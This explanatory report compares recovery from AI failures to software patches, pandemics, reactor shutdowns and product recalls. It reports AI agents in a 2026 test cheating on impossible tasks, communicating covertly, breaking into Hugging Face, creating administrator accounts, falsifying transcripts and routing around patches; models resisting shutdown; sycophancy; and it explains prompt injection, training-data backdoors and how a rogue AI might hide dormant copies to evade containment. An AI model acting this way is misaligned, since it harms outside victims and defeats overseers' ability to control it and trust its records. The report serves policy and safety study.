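OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a good test of the pessimistic view. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with a user's messages, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

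OpenAI therefore took less than a week to contain and repair a behavioural fault in a widely used model, about as long as someone thinking of a software bug would have predicted. But it did so by replacing the whole model with an older version, rather than by finding and correcting the fault. This worked because OpenAI still had the older version, knew how it behaved and controlled the service through which people used the model.

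OpenAI also identified probable causes. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. This diagnosis is fuller than the pessimistic argument would suggest, though less certain than finding a missing line of code. The general tendency to flatter also remained after the rollback, and Goldman (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for it.

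The weakest step was testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead. User approval was a poor safeguard against flattery because flattery pleases users. The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

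### A flaw with no earlier version to return to

Rollback does not help with a weakness that every version shares, such as prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text that it should only process. For example, a model that screens job applications might follow a command that an applicant has put in a CV. Many security specialists compare this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a format that separates commands from data, so that the database never runs the data.

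In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director at the centre, warns against comparing the two. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, or they can mark some passages as data, but the underlying technology still lacks this distinction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection can be.

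The advice is therefore to limit the damage. For instance, a model that reads email from strangers should not have access to powerful tools, and operators should keep records that would reveal an attack. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

This is an expert's judgement about how current models work, not a proof that no defence is possible, and David C describes research on defences as very active. Still, it is reasonable to expect a "fix" to make successful attacks rarer and less harmful, though the operator may never be able to say that the vulnerability is gone.

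Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of break-ins and data leaks before safer tools and habits made the attacks rare. Even when a flaw has a complete technical fix, it can stay common for years if developers do not adopt the fix.

### When good data makes the fault worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found conditions in which training a model on more good examples, an obvious remedy for bad behaviour caused by its training data, makes that behaviour worse.

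In one study's main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed the lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users, the resulting model answered in German to 72 percent of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned another name or no name. The clean data had activated a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

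The effect also appeared with other kinds of data. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were outdated names for birds, and the trait was answering like someone from the 19th century. In another, the examples showed a model gaming the scoring of small tasks, and the researchers measured misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with what people want from an AI system. The researchers also trained a simple image classifier on handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch and the wrong label.

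| Unwanted behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data without the clean examples | With the clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads marked digits as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a regression model. In a simplified version, the strength of the unwanted trait is *ax + bz*, where *x* is 1 if an example involves the task (listing numbers) and *z* is 1 if it contains the trigger (the name Michael). In the poisoned examples, *x* and *z* are both always 1, so the data determine only the sum *a + b*, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. A clean example has *x* = 1, *z* = 0 and no trait, which pushes *a* towards zero, so *b* has to rise to keep fitting the poisoned examples. The model has then linked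 the trait to the name, which can appear in a conversation about anything.

This is a problem for both the "locate" and "test" steps. The same examples did little in one training set and created a backdoor in another, so an auditor who checked them separately could judge them harmless. In the experiment on misaligned answers, their rate did not rise under a normal prompt, so anyone who tested only with normal prompts would have missed the change.

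The researchers used small models and data they constructed for the purpose. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, and adding unrelated data weakened the effect. Nobody has shown that an attempt to repair a widely used model backfired in this way. The experiments show that adding good data can do harm, but they do not measure how often it does.

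Removing the influence of bad data from a trained model is also difficult. Methods for making a model lose what it learned from particular examples are called machine unlearning. The surest is to retrain the model from scratch without those examples, but this is very expensive for a large model and requires knowing which examples to leave out. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly deleted knowledge with a small amount of further training, so these methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it.

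### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI had given these agents hacking exercises to measure their abilities. Some of the exercises were probably impossible, and many agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat.

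METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's repair plans were outside the scope of the investigation, so most of what the public knows about the recovery comes from the two companies involved. Together with METR's findings, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

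- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was.
- **July 4 to 7:** Agent activity crashed a shared internal service. Engineers closed a known security hole and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then let the tests resume.
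- **July 8:** Agents were communicating again by a new route.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that unidentified AI agents had attacked it.
- **July 19 to 21:** An alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents. A day later they found the connection to Hugging Face, and the day after that they made it public.

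Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking another company. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI-assisted monitoring. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had tools for monitoring the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI assessed that system after it knew what to look for.

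In early July, engineers made the first repair the way they would usually fix a security flaw, and it failed less than a day after the tests resumed. Their patch to the service closed one way around the restrictions, but the agents had developed a tendency during training to look for others, and a patch could not remove it.

The later response was much broader. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes stopping the tests, removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created and starting to rebuild the affected systems. Some of the damage remained after the agents that caused it were gone, and on July 19 agents running a different model used material left behind by the earlier ones to regain administrator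 access.

By July 23, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down every task using the main model's family and locked down its weights. Six days later they found one more version still running and shut it down. OpenAI isolated the main model instead of trying to make it safe to use again (the section after next discusses withdrawing a whole model from service).

OpenAI is training future models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also reports that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and controls of OpenAI's public products. The experiments were preliminary, and the controls limit what a model does but may not change the inclinations it learned in training. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was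 still on hold.

Several things remained uncertain:

- **What the agents did.** METR believes it had records of a little over 90 percent of their message-board activity between July 7 and 13. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out that some had also deleted records.
- **How far to trust the analysis.** There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which made mistakes and often described the agents' conduct too charitably.
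- **Why the agents behaved this way.** OpenAI identified contributing patterns in training, such as rewards for cheating that nobody caught. But the investigators could not query the main model, a restriction that drew criticism in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either.
- **What the victims lost.** Hugging Face was still checking in mid-July whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI later confirmed that agents had obtained limited private data and had copied some of it to a public page.

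The bug template leaves out the conflict between containing a model and investigating it. Engineers can safely study a faulty program by running it on a spare machine, but OpenAI restricted its main model because running it was dangerous, which made the cause harder for anyone to investigate. The equivalent of the "locate" step in the patching sequence is finding out how training produces the motives behind such incidents, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to do, ideally with independent researchers.

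### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI needed more than a week after the first alert to find every running version of a model that only a small number of its staff used. If a model has open weights, anyone can download it. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot find the old copies, delete them or make anyone switch. The NHS had the same difficulty with unpatched computers, but hospitals had no reason to want the flaw. Some people may prefer a faulty AI model, for example because it lacks a safeguard.

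The investigation of the break-in also showed why defenders value open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, the services' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, where no provider could interrupt the investigation. For the same reason, a provider could not have switched that copy off if it had turned out to be dangerous.

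### Where the template holds at each stage

Past software bugs are a fairly good guide to recovering from the failure of a chatbot that one company runs and can roll back. They become a less reliable guide as copies of the model spread, as models act without supervision, and as the fault lies more in training than in ordinary code.

| Stage | Where the template holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
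| Detection | Users or staff can see that an output is wrong | The fault pleases users, appears only with a trigger, or occurs where nobody is monitoring |
| Containment | One developer controls every copy and knows where each one is | People have downloaded the weights, or the failure has spread to other systems |
| Repair | The flaw is in conventional software, or a good earlier version exists | Training produced the behaviour, or every version shares the weakness |
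| Restoration | The failure only interrupted a service | Private data have leaked, or people have acted on bad advice |
| Learning | Developers add the missing test or monitoring, as OpenAI did after both of its failures | The next failure takes a form that the new checks do not cover |

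## AI failure as a pandemic

When a developer cannot reach every copy of a failing AI model, people can still try to protect whatever the copies might harm. Health authorities similarly cannot recall or correct a virus, so they slow its spread and then make people immune. The popular story of a pandemic has six stages: first cases, alarm, isolation, a vaccine, immunity and a return to normal.

There is little evidence that the public expects an AI failure to follow the course of a pandemic that ends with a vaccine. Policy specialists compare AI failures to pandemics more often, but they draw mainly on the early stages rather than on the vaccine, which is the reassuring part.

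### How COVID-19 ended

The vaccine did arrive quickly and save many lives. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose outside a clinical trial to December 8, 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Vaccines typically take a decade or more to be authorised, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. A Stanford University study, described in Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*, gave a much lower estimate for a longer period, but even that is a large benefit.

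However, the deadliest year of the pandemic came after the vaccine. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number that past trends would predict. Countries reported only 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, as more lethal variants spread and health systems were severely strained. Vaccine shortages also kept global vaccination campaigns below their targets that year. Excess deaths fell to 3.3 million in 2023, and WHO declared the emergency phase over on May 5 of that year. Global life expectancy was still slightly below its 2019 level.

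Outcomes varied enormously between countries before vaccines could have much effect. *Global health 2050* estimates that in 2020 South Korea had no excess deaths, while deaths were 17 percent above the baseline in the United States and 36 percent above it in Mexico. Policy cannot explain the whole gap, because populations also differ in age and health, but an account that goes straight from the first alarm to vaccines leaves out the period when these differences emerged.

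Immunity was also weaker than the story suggests. Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute during the pandemic, told Lederman and Greenspan in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* (2024) that protection against infection lasts for months to a year, though protection against severe illness lasts longer. By then, Fauci had been vaccinated six times and infected three times. Lasting herd immunity, in which so many people are immune that a disease stops spreading, requires durable protection and a virus that changes little, as with measles. COVID-19 meets neither condition.

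Most epidemics have no clear end. *How epidemics end* (Charters and Heitman, 2021) points out that smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. More often, an epidemic ends when cases fall to a level that a society accepts as normal, and some groups reach that point well before others. Officials can also declare an end too early. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015, then declared a second end to transmission in September and a third in January 2016, when it said it expected more flare-ups.

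People's memories of the same pandemic differ too. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a German study that asked people about the pandemic in 2020 and again in late 2022, when they also had to recall their first answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how much risk they had perceived and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. The researchers did not ask how people remembered the pandemic ending, but the results give reason to doubt that the word "pandemic" brings the same template to everyone's mind.

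### Why the vaccine came so fast

Much of the work behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 was finished before the outbreak. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to modify messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries genetic instructions, so that the body would tolerate it in a vaccine. Other researchers had spent years learning to hold a virus's surface protein in the shape that best provokes immunity. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* explains that scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had found two small changes that stabilise this protein in earlier coronaviruses. Fauci recalled that adapting the method to the new virus took a few days.

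*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023) found $337 million in US government spending on such groundwork between 1985 and 2019. That was about 1 percent of the $31.9 billion the government had spent on these vaccines by March 2022, mostly to buy doses. The government also paid companies to make doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked.

Biology also helped. Most people who caught COVID-19 recovered, which showed that an immune response could clear the virus. Fauci calls such a response "a road-map to a vaccine". HIV researchers have no such guide, because the body's natural response does not clear HIV. They began testing vaccines in the late 1980s and still have none that works.

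The speed therefore depended on years of relevant research and on evidence that the problem had a solution. Neither is guaranteed for an AI failure. Computers do not usually recover from a takeover on their own, so defenders would have no natural recovery to copy.

### What would count as a case, a test or a vaccine

The terms of the pandemic story have rough counterparts in AI only when a failure spreads. For example, a model might copy itself from machine to machine, or a malicious instruction might pass from one AI agent to another.

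| In a pandemic | With a spreading AI failure | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| A case is an infected person | A machine runs an unauthorised copy, or an agent has accepted the malicious instruction | A faulty product has its fault in every copy from the day of release, with no spreading |
| A test finds the virus | Monitoring recognises the copy or its behaviour | A model may behave well when it detects a test |
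| Quarantine separates people | Operators disconnect machines or cut off computing power | Hospitals and banks may depend on the same machines |
| A vaccine prepares people who are still healthy | Engineers close security holes in machines the failure has not reached | The AI may look for other holes |
| Immunity protects people on later exposure | Updated machines resist the attack | Protection may end when either the software or the attack changes |
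| Normal life resumes | Operators reconnect the machines | A hidden copy could start the spread again |

A vaccine changes the people a virus might infect, not the virus. Its closest counterpart in an AI failure is therefore a security update for other machines, not retraining the faulty model. This limits the comparison, because updating other machines would not help people who had lost loans or jobs through a model's unfair decisions.

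Early detection matters because a failure that spreads between machines can grow exponentially. If a failure starts in one machine and each affected machine passes it to *R* others, the *n*th round adds *Rⁿ* machines. When *R* is 3, the fifth round adds 243 machines and the eighth adds 6,561, so stopping the spread three rounds earlier makes the last round 27 times smaller.

In the same model, an outbreak can end while many people or machines remain vulnerable. If a share *p* of machines is immune, each affected machine passes the failure to *R*(1 − *p*) others on average. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. If *R* is 3, protecting just over two-thirds of the machines is enough.

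This result assumes that contacts happen at random. When a virus reaches an immune person, that contact causes no new infection, but an AI agent could keep searching until it found three unprotected machines. Protecting two-thirds of the network would then slow the spread but might not end it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Failures in connected computers can spread like epidemics, and faster. WannaCry spread within a day. The machines it infected shared a vulnerability, much as almost everyone lacked immunity to COVID-19 in early 2020. Many businesses now depend on the same few AI models, so one weakness could likewise expose all of them at once, and national borders would offer little protection.

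The biggest difference is that AI agents can plan ways around containment. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in found a new way to communicate soon after OpenAI's engineers had closed off the old one. A virus can evolve variants that escape immunity, but it cannot study a quarantine and look for a way around it.

Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a classification on this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. In an accidental loss of control, systems interact in a harmful way that nobody intended. For example, automated programs might compete for money or electricity faster than people can intervene. Breaking the connections between the systems stops the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Quarantine is a fairly good model for this kind of failure.

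In an adversarial loss of control, the AI works against efforts to stop it. It might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people relax their restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment from "threat neutralization" and argues that neutralization must be complete before anyone lifts containment. Public health authorities often lift restrictions while some cases remain, because they can tolerate a low level of disease. Planners could not safely lift containment that early if a single surviving copy could rebuild the threat.

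Other differences would make an AI failure easier to contain than a pandemic. A company that runs its own model can change or withdraw all the copies on its servers, which nobody can do with a virus. A large AI system also needs data centres, networks and electricity, and people can cut these off. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down power grids, which would itself endanger a great many people. COVID-19 restrictions were costly too, but they did not cut off electricity.

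Gruetzemacher also accepts that regaining control may be impossible in some cases, and offers no recovery plan for them. Only work done beforehand can help in those cases, such as redesigning power stations so that people can always shut them down by hand.

### What specialists borrow from public health

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three imagined emergencies:

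- a company loses control of a system that is rapidly accelerating AI research
- a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model
- people bypass the safeguards on a downloadable model and use it to make biological weapons

In the third scenario, the AI failure could cause an actual pandemic.

Wasil and colleagues draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness to trace how a warning would travel from the first person to notice a danger to an official with the power to act. They find weak points along the way. Employees of AI companies would probably see the signs first, but the government might not hear from them. A junior official who did hear might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why a system's skill at AI research was a security threat.

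Their proposals include regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff, auditors inside AI companies, emergency drills, and written plans that list the events that would trigger a response. They also propose an AI emergency preparedness office that could draw on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which the United States created after COVID-19.

Wasil had explained the reasons for this model in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review. The pandemic office covers every kind of biological threat, so there is less risk that no agency will handle an unusual one. It also clarifies who is responsible for what, runs drills and advises the president directly. But Wasil warns that scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI models, and that AI threats are more varied than biological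 ones.

These proposals are organised like public health responses, but they include no prediction that a cure will follow. In the loss-of-control scenario, the first 48 hours are spent halting the system's development, securing its weights and gathering experts. Wasil and colleagues think the best time to intervene is before the rapid acceleration starts.

Later work has filled in parts of this system, though much of it borrows from several fields. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers promptly report incidents to a government agency, which would coordinate containment and then use the lessons to strengthen defences. Europe already has reporting deadlines that resemble the rules requiring doctors to report certain diseases. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious and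 irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). China added AI security to its national emergency response plan in February 2025, according to The Strategist.

The British think tank Chatham House treats the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), because a threat to every country produced so little lasting cooperation. Governments disputed where the virus came from, expertise became political, and WHO had no enforcement powers. Chatham House does credit vaccines with eventually reducing deaths sharply. Fauci similarly gave the scientific response an A-plus but said that public health had done much worse. An AI crisis could therefore go badly even if engineers found a remedy. Chatham House recommends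 drafting agreements in advance and forming international teams of technical experts, like those WHO sends to outbreaks.

Preparing for a familiar disaster can leave a country unprepared for one that unfolds differently. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They suggest asking which government capabilities would help in many different AI crises, instead of planning for the most likely one.

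In a small trial of this method, the researchers judged that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but were less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitutes, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The researchers did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, so the results are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

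### Waiting for a cure or preparing for an outbreak

The pandemic comparison can support opposite policies. Someone who remembers scientists producing a vaccine within a year may conclude that enough money and talent would also produce a remedy for an AI failure, and so see less need for restrictions now. (A later section describes an experiment on whether vaccine news made people less willing to practice social distancing.) This optimism has some basis, since defenders would have their own AI tools. But the crucial research behind the vaccine began many years before the pandemic, so the emergency effort alone did not produce it.

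Even for viruses, experts disagree about how far that success will repeat. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* describes goals set by the United States and others of having a vaccine ready within about 100 days of recognising a new threat. One approach is to develop a prototype vaccine for each major family of viruses and adapt it when a related virus appears. Greenspan objected that a new virus might differ from its relatives in an important way. Fauci agreed that the approach relies on new viruses resembling known ones, and doubted that manufacturers could make enough doses for everyone in 100 days. The approach looks less promising for AI because nobody has an equally reliable way to sort future failures into families.

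The history of COVID-19 can also justify acting early. Surveillance is the easiest part of pandemic preparedness to copy, since monitoring and compulsory reporting serve the same purpose for AI as for disease. Stockpiling is harder because nobody can store a remedy for an unknown failure, but communities can store what they would need while computers were down. Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends local reserves of medicine, fuel, food and water for large cyberattacks, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties when their IT systems are impaired. Gruetzemacher adds that officials would be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they knew people could get through it safely.

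Surveillance and stockpiles are compatible with letting companies release whatever they like, but laboratory safety rules restrict dangerous work before anything escapes. Wasil's article contrasts biological research, which faces such rules, with AI development at companies used to moving fast. Wasil and colleagues suggest keeping the most powerful models in data centres with no outside connection, and requiring developers to show that a potentially dangerous model is safe enough before they publish its weights.

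They favour prevention for both the stolen model and the downloadable one, because nobody can "unrelease" weights. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a crisis exercise in which senior officials met the same difficulty. In the first round, criminals were exploiting a fictional model whose government backing gave the officials some leverage over it. The second round introduced an equally capable model with open weights and few safety constraints, and the officials no longer had that leverage.

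## AI failure as a reactor accident or faulty product, and the off switch

A company that runs every copy of its own AI model can deal with a failure by shutting the model down. Shutting down a damaged reactor or recalling a faulty car works in much the same way, because the danger is in a particular place or product that someone can take out of use. People usually call the AI equivalent an off switch, which can refer to anything from cutting off users' access to cutting the power.

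No survey has shown that the public thinks of reactor accidents or product recalls when picturing an AI failure, but in a poll described later in this report, 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch.

### The reactors that shut down and still melted

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan while three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant were running. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, all the control rods went into the three cores automatically. That stopped the chain reaction, so in the everyday sense the reactors were off.

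Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it continues to decay. Cooling systems must remove this heat, and most need electricity to run or be controlled. The earthquake had cut the plant's outside power, so emergency diesel generators started up, as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a wave that reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level came over seawalls built for 5.5 metres. It left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators working.

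The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes how the three cores then overheated, the fuel melted, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea. In Units 1 and 2, the operators had also lost the instruments they needed to monitor the reactors, and they had no procedure for losing all power at once. Just before the tsunami, the Unit 1 operators had followed their instructions and stopped a cooling system because it was working too fast. They could not restart it after the wave.

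Hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4 was not running that day, but TEPCO believes hydrogen reached it from Unit 3 through the two units' exhaust pipes, which joined.

More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and many still could not return four years later. Japanese authorities estimated that decommissioning the plant would take 30 to 40 years. The IAEA notes that Japan previously had no policy for cleaning up land after a nuclear accident, partly because plant operators and regulators had assumed one of this size was unthinkable.

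The same earthquake also provides evidence for the template, because shutdown worked at the reactors where the cooling needed afterwards also worked. Operators safely shut down every running reactor at the four other nuclear plants along the coast. At Fukushima Daiichi, the surviving generator kept supplying Unit 6, and engineers could share its power with Unit 5 through a link installed nearly a decade earlier.

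Switching off an AI system does not stop everything it has set in motion, even though the system has no decay heat. It may have placed orders, installed software, handed tasks to other systems or, as in the Hugging Face break-in, left behind material that other agents can use. People also have to replace the work the model was doing. If a hospital uses it to schedule operations, for example, staff need another way to schedule them that afternoon. A description of Fukushima that ended with the control rods would leave out the accident, and someone who pictures only the off switch will likewise overlook both of these problems.

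### Recalls that leave faulty cars on the road

A recall applies to a product that customers already have. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must inform the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, write to the owners and offer a free repair. Many owners get the repair late or not at all.

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls issued between 2010 and 2022. By the fifth quarterly report on each recall, major manufacturers had fixed 61 percent of the vehicles. The figure ranged from 52 percent for recalls issued in 2015 to 69 percent for those issued in 2022. NHTSA leaves out vehicles that manufacturers report as scrapped, stolen or exported, so scrapped cars do not explain the shortfall.

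When a manufacturer could offer a recall repair within 60 days of reporting the defect, about 80 percent of vehicles got it, compared with about 50 percent when the repair took a year to become available. NHTSA suggests that owners who hear of a defect and then find no repair available may become frustrated or lose interest. Older cars also have lower repair rates, perhaps because they change hands and their owners visit dealers less often. Both problems affected the enormous recall of Takata air bags, since replacement parts were scarce and many of the cars were old. After five quarters, Mercedes-Benz had fixed only 12 percent of its vehicles in the Takata recalls, compared with 70 percent in its other recalls.

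Some owners get the repair after the fifth quarter, so these figures do not show how many cars are never repaired. The figures also come from manufacturers, and NHTSA cannot verify them. But an older US Government Accountability Office (GAO) review, *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011), states that many recalled vehicles are never fixed.

An AI company that hosts its own model can carry out a recall much better than a carmaker, because it can remove the model from every customer at once without anyone visiting a dealer. A company that has released the weights will probably do much worse than a carmaker, since it does not have a list of owners to contact. People who expect an AI recall to go like a car recall could therefore be too pessimistic about hosted models and too optimistic about models whose weights have been released.

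### Three places for an off switch

"Switching it off" could mean cutting off the specialised chips that AI systems run on, withdrawing a model from its users, or cutting the power or network connection. The times in the table are rough estimates because nobody has tried most of these measures on a large scale.

| What someone cuts off | Who could do it | How quickly | What it would miss | What else would stop |
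|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips | Data centre owners, or governments with legal authority over them | Quickly at a known site, but perhaps years to arrange between countries | Copies on untracked chips or personal computers | Other work on the same chips |
| The deployed model | Its developer, or a cloud company that hosts it | Within a day if the developer knows where every copy is | Downloaded or stolen copies, and similar models from other companies | Products and services built on the model |
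| Power or network | Grid operators, internet providers or governments | Perhaps hours, if they have a plan | Sites with their own power, and copies that restart later | Hospitals, payments and communications, including those of the people responding |

The largest AI models need many advanced chips, which companies mostly keep in data centres, so governments have something physical to count and inspect. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how close various controls were to being usable. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction and wants the world to be able to halt its development.

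They saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres, or restricting chips inside a data centre, for instance with a kill switch. They gave their lowest rating to chips that would verify their own location or enforce rules on their own use, and to controls on personal computers. That rating was for measures without even a working prototype. By this assessment, in 2025 a government with the legal power could have shut off a data centre it knew about, but could not have remotely disabled chips it had lost track of.

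A limit on training also wouldn't stop a model that already exists. To stop that model, authorities would have to control inference, which is the use of a trained model to produce answers or actions. Better algorithms could make this harder by reducing the number of chips needed for dangerous work.

Withdrawing a **deployed model** is the only one of the three that companies do routinely. The developer can remove the model from its app, block outside programs from using it, and stop the copies on its own servers. This depends on knowing where every copy is running, which OpenAI was slow to find out after the Hugging Face break-in. In tests, some models have also acted to avoid being shut down, an ability that the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll covered.

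A developer can withdraw a model from some uses and leave it available for others. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch to another model in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. This gives the company much finer control than a single off switch, but it depends on the company recognising which conversations are risky.

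Barnett and colleagues think an AI system confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward to shut down. If copies have spread across personal computers, they think finding them all could be effectively impossible, and they do not know whether any shutdown would be technically feasible. They suggest further research on measures such as cutting parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics over a wide area.

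*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against a dangerous AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and an AI built to fight the rogue one. All three might not work and could do great harm to bystanders.

Data centres normally have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, so cutting the grid supply might black out the surrounding town before it stopped the AI. A wide blackout could also hamper recovery, because engineers need working computers and communications to look for remaining copies of the AI and restore services. The operators at Fukushima similarly needed electricity to cool reactors that had already shut down.

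### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, until then the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in an online discussion with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days.

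*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to it. Some posts did both. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its disappearance without notice "a huge blow to business". Others wrote about losing a friend. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote that they had "cried all morning".

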